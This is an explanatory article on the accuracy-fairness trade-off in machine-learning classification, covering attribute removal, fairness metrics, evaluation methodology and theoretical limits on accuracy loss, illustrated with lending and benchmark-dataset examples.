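# The accuracy-fairness trade-off in classification: when removing sensitive information costs accuracy and when it does not

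## What a classifier, a sensitive attribute and a trade-off are

A classifier is a rule for sorting people or things into classes, and a computer usually fits it to past records. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, courts to predict which defendants will reoffend, and hospitals to predict which patients need extra care. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not unfairly influence such decisions. When an organization deletes that attribute from its data, or adjusts the classifier so that groups fare more equally, its predictions sometimes become less accurate. Researchers call this the accuracy-fairness trade-off. Many regard it as inherent in prediction, while others attribute it to how researchers measure accuracy. On some datasets, these changes hardly affect the predictions.

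### A lender deletes the sex column

The law often requires lenders to leave sensitive attributes out of credit decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal for lenders to consider sex when they judge creditworthiness, according to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019). INSEAD Knowledge's *How anti-discriminatory measures can worsen AI bias* reports that Singapore lets lenders collect and use gender data, the European Union and Canada let them collect it but not use it in individual lending decisions, and the United States prohibits both. A lender that is not allowed to record sex cannot check directly how its decisions affect men and women.

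Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, tested such a deletion on 79,386 car loans that a European bank granted between 2003 and 2009. They fitted one model to predict default with sex as an input and another without it. Sex was a statistically significant predictor, and 1.30% of the women had missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.82% of the men. Yet deleting sex from the inputs barely changed the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. On loans held back for testing, it went from 0.8901 to 0.8898, which is well within chance variation.

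The decisions changed much more. Andreeva and Matuszyk simulated a lender that rejects the riskiest 60% of unmarried customers. With sex in the model, the lender rejects 71% of the men and 45% of the women; without it, the lender rejects 65% of the men and 54% of the women. Removing sex narrowed the gap from 26 percentage points to 11, partly by rejecting more women, who were the better risks. These customers had all received loans, so the figures exclude applicants the bank had turned away. Whether this result is fairer, and whether anything was lost, depends on the measures used.

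### The measures, on ten loans

This section uses ten invented borrowers to define its terms. The classifier gives each borrower a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the borrower will repay. It computes the score from the features (X), such as income and length of employment, without using the sensitive attribute (A), here sex. The label (Y) records whether the borrower repaid, and repayment is the positive label.

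| | Scores of those who repaid | Scores of those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Women | 0.85, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 |

To turn scores into predictions, the lender sets a threshold and approves everyone above it. At a threshold of 0.5, it approves four men and one woman. The right threshold depends on the benefits and costs of each decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* as t = (b₀ + c₀) / (b₀ + c₀ + b₁ + c₁). For a lender, b₀ is the benefit of refusing someone who would default, c₀ the loss from lending to them, b₁ the gain from lending to someone who would repay, and c₁ the cost of refusing them. If all four are equal, t is 0.5, which also maximizes accuracy when the scores are the true probabilities. If a default loses 9,000 euros, a good loan earns 1,000 and refusals have no cost or benefit,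 t rises to 0.9.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. At the 0.5 threshold it is 7 out of 10, because the classifier wrongly approves the man at 0.60 and wrongly refuses the man at 0.30 and the woman at 0.45. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Here the lender approves 4 of 6 repayers and refuses 3 of 4 defaulters, so balanced accuracy is 71%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) uses balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. The difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy matters when one label is rare. In the car-loan test data only 1.7% of customers defaulted, so a lender who approved everybody would have an accuracy of 98.3% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

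Two further measures concern ranking. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In the table, the repayer has the higher score in 21 of the 24 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, so the AUC is 0.875. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Precision among the top k is the share of positive labels among the k highest scores. For k = 5 it is 4 out of 5. This is the natural measure for a bank that can grant only a limited number of loans, a case that Kamiran and Calders (2011) assume in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*.

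Fairness measures compare groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, which here is 80% for the men and 40% for the women. Demographic parity holds if each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The lender does not meet it at the 0.5 threshold, approving 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two alternatives in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In the table, these rates are 3 of 4 for men and 1 of 2 for women. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the lender approves the only man who defaulted and none of the three women who did. A larger example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also fails both criteria, with true positive rates of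 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4.

Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy depends partly on which of these definitions is used. A perfect predictor would approve four of the five men and two of the five women. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, as any perfect predictor does when base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues made it a main argument for their definitions that equalized odds becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate.

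### Restricting what goes in and restricting what comes out

Removing sensitive attributes and imposing a fairness constraint are different interventions, though people often confuse them. Removal restricts the classifier's inputs, so that in the notation of *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026), the prediction becomes Ŷ = f(X \ X′), where X′ stands for the sensitive attributes that the classifier may no longer use. The literature calls this "fairness through unawareness" or "anti-classification". The resulting classifier is attribute-blind, meaning that two people who differ only in sex, for example, receive the same decision. A fairness constraint applies to the outputs instead. It might require equal approval rates for men and women without specifying how the classifier achieves them.

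Removing sex from the car loan model did not equalize outcomes, since the model still rejected 65% of the unmarried men and 54% of the women. The gap remained because of proxies, which are features or combinations of features that can be used to guess the sensitive attribute. In that dataset, marital status, income and occupation all had direct statistical links to sex. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) likewise finds that information about gender reaches a credit model through other features. One can measure proxy strength by training a second classifier to predict A from X and taking its AUC (sAUC for short). Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, did this for about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program and obtained 0.59, so the remaining features predicted gender only slightly better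 than chance.

A lender can just as easily equalize outcomes without removing sensitive information. If the lender with ten borrowers sets a threshold of 0.65 for men and 0.30 for women, it approves three men and three women. Demographic parity holds exactly, and the rule is attribute-aware because applying it requires knowing the borrower's sex. Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity has this form, with a separate threshold for each group, provided that the scores are the true probabilities given both X and A.

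Some laws and policies call for equal selection rates across groups and also forbid using the sensitive attribute to make decisions. A classifier can then equalize the rates only through proxies, which are features correlated with the attribute. Lipton and colleagues showed this with 2,000 artificial job candidates. Past hiring in these data depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. The researchers trained a classifier toward equal hiring rates, using sex during training but withholding it when the classifier made predictions. The classifier nearly equalized the rates by favoring long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience who would otherwise have been hired, and it selected several long-haired men with less experience who would otherwise have been rejected.

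### The simple argument, and what it takes for granted

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate classifier possible for a given set of inputs when the true probabilities are known. It predicts a positive label when the probability of that label is at least 50%. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans with otherwise identical files, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would repay. If the classifier can use sex, it approves the women, refuses the men and classifies 120 of the 200 people correctly. Without sex, everyone has the same 50% probability of repaying, and no rule can be expected to classify more than 100 people correctly, so removing sex lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. If 80 of the women and 60 of the men would repay instead, the best rule approves everyone with or without sex as an input, and classifies 140 people correctly. Removing sex then doesn't lower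 accuracy, even though sex still predicts repayment.

Requiring a classifier to ignore A or to satisfy a fairness constraint can never raise the best attainable accuracy. The rules that meet either requirement are a subset of all the rules that can use X and A, and the best rule in a subset cannot be more accurate than the best rule in the whole set. The two are equally accurate if one of the best rules overall is already in the subset. Menon and Williamson relate the size of the loss to how closely the label and the sensitive attribute align. For the ten borrowers, separate thresholds of 0.65 for men and 0.40 for women give nine correct predictions. A single threshold for everybody gives at most eight, and so does any pair of thresholds with equal approval rates.

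As mathematics this is beyond dispute. Applying it to a real lender takes three premises that often go unstated.

One condition for a trade-off is that the lender already uses the best available model. Kamiran and Calders argue that if the learning methods are perfect, removing the sensitive attribute must make the model worse, because "we have strictly less information". The lender who began with a threshold of 0.5 had seven correct predictions and a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates. Moving to equal approval rates gives eight correct predictions and no gap, because the original threshold was a poor choice. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found the same pattern using 26 million sales from 2,844 counties to study US property tax assessment, where owners of cheap homes tend to pay too high a share. When extra property features made their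 simulated assessments more accurate, the assessments also became fairer more than 99% of the time. That percentage does not carry over to lending, because they predicted prices, not classes, and measured fairness by how evenly the tax falls across home values. But in lending too, an organization well below the trade-off curve, which marks the highest accuracy attainable at each level of unfairness, can improve both accuracy and fairness.

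The argument also assumes unlimited data, because it concerns true probabilities, which a finite sample only approximates. With finite data, an extra column gives a learning algorithm another way to fit noise. On the training sample of car loans, the model without sex had the higher AUC, by 0.9211 to 0.9207. That difference is too small to interpret, but a measured gain from deleting a column would not contradict the argument. The problem is worse with smaller datasets. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) attributes unstable results on COMPAS partly to the dataset's size of several thousand defendants, since powerful classifiers can pick up spurious correlations in it.

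Researchers disagree most about the premise that the labels are right. Accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels, as Cooper and Abrams (2021) note in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that repeats this error is counted as accurate. Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong more often, or in one direction, for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel use arrest records as an example, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates even when they commit the same minor drug offense.

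A single wrong label can change which rule looks more accurate. Suppose the woman with a score of 0.35 repaid, but a clerk mistakenly recorded a default. Judged by what happened, approving the top three men and the top three women makes nine correct decisions, while the rule that looked best by the recorded labels makes eight. Cooper and Abrams conclude that setting accuracy against fairness is a modeling choice, not a discovery. Kamiran and Calders had conceded that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they kept it as their measure because any alternative requires guessing which labels are wrong. Both positions are compatible with the simple argument. They differ over whether agreement with the recorded labels is what we should want to preserve.

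### Datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. Adult, also known as Census Income, contains records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the 32,561 records that Lipton and colleagues used, 30.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than that. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers of a German bank, and the task is to classify each as a good or bad credit risk. COMPAS, named after a commercial risk-scoring tool, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will face a new criminal charge within two years. Folktables is a newer and much larger collection that researchers built from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey as a successor to Adult. Its tasks include predicting US residents' income, employment and public health coverage.

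## How to measure what removal costs

The accuracy lost to an intervention is the accuracy of the best classifier before it minus the accuracy afterwards, both measured on the same unaltered test data. To measure this loss, an analyst chooses measures of accuracy and fairness, trains the strongest unrestricted model as a baseline, and applies the intervention to the training data only. The analyst then tests both classifiers, repeats the process over many random splits into training and test data, and reports the whole trade-off curve with its uncertainty. Skipping a step can hide a real loss or make one appear by chance.

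### Choose the measures first

An analyst who chooses the performance measure after seeing the results can pick one that shows no loss. The choice matters most when the outcome is rare, as with the car loans, where approving everybody would be 98.3% accurate. A useful model may be no more accurate than that. Suppose 170 of 10,000 applicants would default, and a model refuses 85 of them along with 85 applicants who would repay. It wrongly approves the other 85 defaulters, so it makes 170 errors and is also 98.3% accurate. If the lender then deletes some columns and the new model approves everybody, accuracy does not change, but balanced accuracy falls from 74.6% to 50%.

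Average accuracy can also hide a loss that falls on a small group. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines one algorithm as more accurate than another only if it is more accurate for each group.

### Train a strong baseline

Suppose a well-tuned model reaches 80% accuracy with all the columns and 78% without the sensitive ones. An analyst who tunes only the model without the sensitive columns might get 78% from both, and wrongly conclude that removal does not reduce accuracy. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found this imbalance in the code of an earlier comparison, which tuned the fairness methods but not the ordinary models. That code also chose settings by their results on the test data, which makes the chosen models look better than they are. Analysts should choose settings on validation data,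 kept separate from the training and test data.

Schelter and colleagues then ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit with and without tuning. In many cases tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less from split to split. Failing to scale numeric features is a simpler oversight, but it can do more damage. On a dataset of 118 firefighters' promotions, logistic regression without scaling often had an accuracy below 50%.

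### Alter the training data and leave the test data alone

When the intervention only deletes a column, the two models are easy to compare. The analyst tests both on the same people and the same labels, and keeps the sensitive attribute in a separate file to calculate fairness. Methods that transform the data are riskier because some of them change the labels.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a benchmark called FairPrep, unrelated to the 2019 tool of the same name, that covers four pre-processing methods and five datasets. One method, learned fair representations, re-encodes each record to hide the person's group. On COMPAS, it cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161, out of 5,278. A classifier that never predicts a positive label would be 97% accurate on the rewritten labels and 47% accurate on the original ones. On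 German Credit, the method made all 1,000 labels positive. As the paper describes it, the benchmark transforms the whole dataset before splitting it, so the test labels can change too. Anyone who uses it to measure lost accuracy should therefore check predictions against the original labels.

Dropping incomplete records alters the test data too. In the Adult data that Schelter and colleagues used, 2,399 of 32,561 records had missing values. Only 14% of the people in those records had high incomes, compared with 24% of the others. Country of origin was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

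### Repeat the split

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models on different random resamples of the COMPAS training data. All 100 made the same prediction about one defendant, but they split evenly over another. To measure such disagreement, the researchers calculate the probability that two models from the same process agree about a person:

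1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, B₀ the number that predict a negative label and B₁ the number that predict a positive one. The researchers also trained 101 random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The agreement was below 0.7 for about half of the COMPAS defendants and close to 0.5, the level expected from coin tosses, for nearly a quarter.

Retraining alone can change many predictions, so a model trained with a column and one trained without it may differ in accuracy even if the column was useless. Training both models on each of many splits of the data and averaging the differences in accuracy removes most of this noise.

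Cooper and colleagues found little evidence of a trade-off. When they averaged over many models, error rates were nearly equal across groups on most benchmarks without any fairness intervention. On COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 percentage points. Their results for combined models are less persuasive, because those models may make no prediction when agreement is low. With random forests and an agreement cut-off of 0.75, they would make no prediction for almost half of the COMPAS defendants. Equal error rates also don't show how much accuracy would be lost by equalizing approval rates.

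### Count the test cases

When two classifiers face the same test set, only the people whom exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the comparison. McNemar's test uses these cases, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that treats the two accuracies as independent. Let d be the share of such people and δ the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the required number of test cases is

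n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. It gives these approximate numbers:

| Share of people whom exactly one classifier gets right | Cases needed to detect a 1-point difference | Cases needed to detect a 2-point difference |
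|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 |

A simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) is consistent with the middle row. With 2,000 test cases, the chance of detecting a two-point difference was nearly 80%. With 500, it was about 25%, and the differences that reached significance were on average about twice the true size.

Common benchmarks are often too small to reliably detect the accuracy lost by removing sensitive information. A test set made of a fifth of German Credit has 200 people. If exactly one of the two classifiers being compared is correct for 10% of them, the smallest difference in accuracy that a significance test can reliably detect is about 6 percentage points. For a fifth of COMPAS it is nearly 3 points, and for a fifth of Adult just under 1. A finding of no significant loss on German Credit is therefore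 compatible with a loss of several points. Repeating the split does not solve this, because every split draws on the same 1,000 people.

Measuring fairness gaps can require even more data, because each group supplies only part of the sample. *Comparative Separation* (2026) recommends calculating in advance how many cases a test of equalized odds needs. By the standard formula for comparing two separate groups, distinguishing true positive rates of 75% and 70% takes about 1,250 people with positive labels in each group.

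### Draw the whole curve

Removal usually changes both accuracy and unfairness, so one pair of numbers is not enough to judge whether the trade was good. The trade-off curve makes that judgment possible because it gives the best accuracy available at the new level of unfairness.

A common way to trace the curve is to train many models, each minimizing error + λ × unfairness with a different weight λ. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that this misses any part of the curve that bends inward. They instead minimize the larger of (1 − λ) × error and λ × unfairness, after putting both on a common scale. They pool the models from many splits and discard any model that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.

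The curve is an estimate that varies with the sample. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) tested a single model on two random samples from COMPAS, and one of the resulting curves looked clearly worse than the other between 62% and 66% accuracy. They therefore put confidence intervals around the curve. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions and gives a margin of error for accuracy of √(ln(2/α) / 2n), where n is the number of cases and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At that confidence level, a margin of one percentage point requires about 18,400 cases.

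### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They used five Folktables datasets with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey with 49,075 records. They ran each Folktables task once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 tasks including the survey. For each task, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 11,000 models. Four of the algorithms were ordinary, and the other 16 included a fairness method that changes the training data or the training process. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

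Cruz and Hardt asked whether any other fairness method beats post-processing, which here means setting a separate threshold for each group after training. Many researchers had assumed that more sophisticated methods would. Cruz and Hardt identified two confounders in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually made post-processing equalize error rates exactly but let other methods equalize them only approximately, which reduces accuracy less. The methods also started from underlying models that differed in accuracy, so one method could look better merely because its model was better.

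To remove the first confounder, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate group thresholds for any permitted gap, with some random decisions where necessary. To remove the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which recovers the unrestricted model behind a fairness-constrained one. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Take a trained model, with or without a fairness method, and keep its scores.
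2. On validation data, choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, and ignore fairness. This is unprocessing.
3. Do this for all 1,000 models and select the most accurate result.
4. Using the selected model's scores, find the best thresholds for each permitted gap, from zero up to the model's own gap in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

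In all 11 tasks, the curve from this one model matched or beat every other model, within the 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model could therefore achieve any Pareto-optimal combination of accuracy and equal error rates that the other methods reached. Hardt and colleagues had given a reason to expect this in 2016 by proving that post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. On all five Folktables datasets, the best model used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and tends to do well on tabular data.

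The evidence covers only tabular data and equalized odds, and the confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide. With two racial groups, two of the Folktables tasks had gaps below one percentage point before any intervention, so they were weak tests. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which post-processing is not optimal, though none of the 11 tasks was such a case. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because both datasets contain errors and German Credit is also small.

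### What the comparison implies for removal

An analyst should compare the accuracy after removal with that of the best alternative at the same level of unfairness. Suppose the full model has 82% accuracy and a 20-point gap in error rates between groups, and deleting some columns gives 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Deletion has lowered accuracy by 2 points. If adjusting the full model's thresholds gives 81.5% accuracy at the same 10-point gap, then narrowing the gap required only half a point of that loss, and the other 1.5 points come from using deletion to do it. An organization whose only aim is equal error rates would do better to keep the columns and adjust the thresholds.

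On two of the Folktables datasets, the most accurate model came from a method that removes the features' linear correlation with race. But unprocessing then set thresholds by race, which brought race back into the decisions, so this result does not show that removing racial information did not reduce accuracy.

The main practical obstacle to setting separate thresholds for each group is that many lenders are not allowed to use the sensitive attribute in their decisions. Auerbach and colleagues explain that US federal law distinguishes disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than another, from disparate treatment, where an organization intentionally treats people differently because of their group. Separate thresholds by race or sex may count as disparate treatment. An organization that can't use the attribute needs a trade-off curve for attribute-blind rules only. At any given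 level of unfairness, the best attribute-blind rule is at most as accurate as the best attribute-aware rule.

Auerbach and colleagues offer a test that works with such restrictions. In many US cases, a policy with a disparate impact is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate purpose. The analyst searches for an alternative on half of the data, then uses the other half to test whether it is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap between them. After repeating this over many splits, the analyst concludes that an improvement exists if the median p-value is below half the usual significance level. Using the median makes it harder to get a significant result by reporting one lucky split. The test showed that a hospital algorithm that selected patients for extra care could be made much fairer without losing accuracy.

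### Replies and newer standards

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes methods that act during training as typically giving the best trade-off, a view that Cruz and Hardt dispute. Sakata and Fukuchi argue in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) that post-processing often loses accuracy, and they report consistently better results than a post-processing baseline. But they measure fairness by demographic parity, and their own method also ends by setting group thresholds. Its advantage comes from training a neural network to produce features that suit those thresholds.

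Taufiq and colleagues found stronger contrary evidence in experiments with neural networks on tables, images and text. For one post-processing method, 35% of the results were worse than chance variation could explain, compared with 2% for networks trained separately with a fairness penalty. They did not test Cruz and Hardt's procedure, but their results are a reason not to assume that its success extends to images and text. Theory suggests that how well post-processing works depends on the quality of the original scores. According to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), it does as well as training-time methods if those scores are accurate on average within a rich enough collection of subgroups.

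Proposed evaluation standards address parts of the procedure. The 2025 FairPrep benchmark reports balanced accuracy and several fairness measures at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, so researchers can't report only the threshold that suits them. In its published example, reweighing the Adult training data narrowed most fairness gaps and left balanced accuracy about the same. However, the paper describes only one split into training, validation and test data and gives no confidence intervals for that example. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for each fairness method, including the datasets its developers tested it on. It also cites research against using Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as benchmarks, and FairPrep uses all three.

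A bank's test data, like the car loan records, leave out everyone the bank refused, and no benchmark of this kind can supply the missing outcomes. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, shows that for some measures of error the available data still limit where the trade-off curve can lie. Sometimes the data are enough to prove that the current rule is not on the curve. In that case, Liu constructs an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

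## How to estimate the unavoidable cost in advance

Some of the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement is due to the method an organization chooses, and the rest would be lost even with the best possible rule. Estimating the unavoidable part helps an organization decide what to attempt and recognize when a measured loss is larger than necessary. Three theoretical results address the unavoidable loss for demographic parity, and they concern limits on a classifier's outputs. Hiding the sensitive attribute can add to the loss because the classifier then has less information.

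### What a perfect classifier would lose

Kamiran and Calders begin with a classifier that predicts every label correctly, so its gap in positive predictions equals the difference in base rates. Any change to its predictions creates errors. Their first theorem gives the minimum number of errors needed to narrow the gap by a given amount.

Their version of Adult has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and 19.45 percentage points more of the men have high incomes. One false positive for a woman raises the women's positive rate by 1/16,192. One false negative for a man lowers the men's rate by 1/32,650. Each counts as one error, but the woman's narrows the gap about twice as much. The cheapest approach therefore changes predictions only in the smaller group:

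accuracy cost = (smaller group's share of the population) × (reduction in the gap)

Women make up 33.15% of the records, so removing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 0.3315 × 19.45, or about 6.4 percentage points. The classifier would wrongly predict a high income for about 3,150 women.

A bank with a fixed number of loans cannot simply approve more people. If the overall positive rate has to stay the same, each false positive for a woman requires a false negative for a man, and the formula becomes

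accuracy cost = 2 × (women's share) × (men's share) × (reduction in the gap)

On the Adult dataset, this gives an accuracy loss of 8.6 points, from about 2,100 errors in each group. Both formulas are linear, so closing half the gap loses half as much accuracy. The loss per point of gap closed depends only on the groups' relative sizes. If the two groups are equally large, it is half a point under either formula. If one group is a tenth of the population, it is 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the formula.

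The second theorem covers classifiers that make mistakes. It assumes that the organization reverses some predictions, choosing at random among people with the same group and predicted label. Reversing a wrong prediction corrects it. If acc is the share of all predictions that are correct, each reversal therefore loses acc − (1 − acc), or 2acc − 1, correct predictions on average, and the accuracy loss in the first theorem is multiplied by this factor. A decision tree that Kamiran and Calders trained on Adult was 86.05% accurate and had a gap of 16.48 points. Closing the gap with random reversals would lower its accuracy by 0.721 × 0.3315 × 16.48, or about 3.9 points.

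The calculation assumes that the reversed predictions are correct as often as the others, which is doubtful on Adult. Only about 11% of the women had high incomes, so a negative prediction for a woman is correct about 89% of the time even if the classifier uses no other information about her. Reversing it therefore lowers accuracy by more than the formula estimates.

Reversing predictions at random also loses more accuracy than necessary. Most classifiers produce scores, so an organization can start with the people closest to the threshold, whose predictions are least certain. When Kamiran and Calders tested this on the Adult dataset with three kinds of classifier, it lost considerably less accuracy than random reversal. Narrowing the gap reduces accuracy only slightly at first, but each further point reduces it more as the changes reach people with more certain predictions. All these rules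 use sex to make predictions, so Kamiran and Calders treat them as a best case for attribute-blind classifiers.

### A lower limit on total error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that holds for every algorithm and every set of features. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

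error₀ + error₁ ≥ |base rate₀ − base rate₁|

To prove this limit, suppose both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate r. Within a group, each mistake changes the difference between the numbers of positive predictions and positive labels by at most one, so the group's error rate is at least the distance between r and its base rate. The distances from r to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so the two error rates do too. If the classifier leaves a gap in positive rates, the limit falls by the size of that gap.

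In the Adult data that Zhao and Gordon used, the base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 0.197, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.9% or more. Multiplying the difference in base rates by the smaller group's share of the data gives a minimum for the overall error rate. With Kamiran and Calders's counts, this minimum is again 6.4%, so no classifier that satisfies demographic parity on those data can be more than 93.6% accurate.

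The theorem gives a minimum for total error, but an organization wants to know how much error fairness would add. In the earlier example of ten borrowers, the base rates are 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.4. The most accurate pair of thresholds, 0.65 for men and 0.40 for women, makes one mistake among the five men and none among the five women, so its error rates add up to 0.2. Demographic parity must therefore add at least 0.2, or one more mistake, and thresholds of 0.65 for men and 0.30 for women add exactly one.

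On Adult, the theorem does not imply that a fairness intervention must add any error, because the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network already summed to 0.275, well above the theorem's lower bound of 0.197. They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network that tried to guess each person's sex from the first one's internal features. With a moderate penalty for revealing sex, the gap in positive predictions fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, and overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. With a penalty ten times as large, the gap was still 2.8 points, but overall error reached 20.1%. Zhao and Gordon present the rising errors as confirmation of their theory, but the theory is also compatible with no rise at all. The larger penalty added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points, which looks more like a flaw in the training method than an unavoidable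 loss of accuracy.

### Whose predictions have to change

Base rates and group sizes do not settle what an imperfect classifier will lose. That also depends on how certain the predictions are for the people whose treatment must change. Menon and Williamson derive the best rule for any chosen balance between accuracy and fairness. They combine the two goals into one sum, to which each person contributes separately. A positive prediction for someone with features x changes the expected number of errors by an amount that depends on P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of a positive label. It changes the gap by an amount that depends on P(A = 1 | x), the probability that the person belongs to group 1. The best rule makes a positive prediction whenever this improves the sum. For accuracy and demographic parity, that happens when

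P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + λ(P(A = 1 | x) − p)

Here group 1 is the group with the higher positive rate, p is its share of the population, and λ sets the weight on fairness. If λ is zero, everyone faces a threshold of ½. Otherwise the threshold depends on how likely a person is to belong to group 1, given their features. Suppose men are group 1, p is 0.5 and λ is 0.2. An applicant with a 90% probability of being a man then needs a 58% chance of repaying to be approved, while one with a 10% probability needs only 42%. In the same way, hair length mattered in Lipton and colleagues' hiring experiment because it changed the estimate of the candidate's sex, even though it had no bearing on the job.

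If the classifier can use A, then P(A = 1 | x) is always 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to one threshold for each group. The smaller group's threshold moves further. On the Adult dataset, the threshold for women would fall about twice as far as the threshold for men would rise.

The cost of the rule follows from the same reasoning. Changing a prediction about someone with a 55% chance of a positive label loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 correct predictions on average, and changing one about someone with a 95% chance loses 0.90. In general:

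accuracy cost = the average of |2P(Y = 1 | x) − 1|, counting zero for people whose prediction stays the same

Suppose the scores of the ten borrowers are their true probabilities of repaying, and set aside how the loans turned out. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves four men and one woman. With thresholds of 0.66 for men and 0.34 for women, it approves three of each. The man at 0.60 loses his loan, and the women at 0.45 and 0.35 gain one. These changes reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, a total of 0.60 out of ten, so expected accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders's formula for random reversals would give a fall of 14.7 points.

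According to Menon and Williamson, the loss of accuracy is large when the features that predict the label also predict the sensitive attribute, and when people's labels are easy to predict. In their example, a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group 1 when x is above some number t. If t is 0, the label and the group coincide, and demographic parity lowers accuracy by 50 points. If t is 0.5, it lowers accuracy by about 17 points.

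The unavoidable loss of accuracy is exactly zero when a classifier that maximizes accuracy without restrictions already satisfies the fairness requirement. This can happen even when base rates differ, as in the earlier example, where the most accurate rule approved all 200 applicants. The loss is also zero for attribute-blind classifiers if the features contain no information about A, because P(A = 1 | x) then equals p for everybody and no threshold changes.

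Even when base rates are equal, equalizing approval rates can reduce accuracy. Suppose half the men have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance, while three-quarters of the women have a 60% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. Both base rates are 50%, so Zhao and Gordon's limit is zero. But the most accurate rule approves 50% of the men and 75% of the women. If there are as many women as men, the way to equalize these rates with the least loss of accuracy is to refuse a third of the women with a 60% chance, which lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

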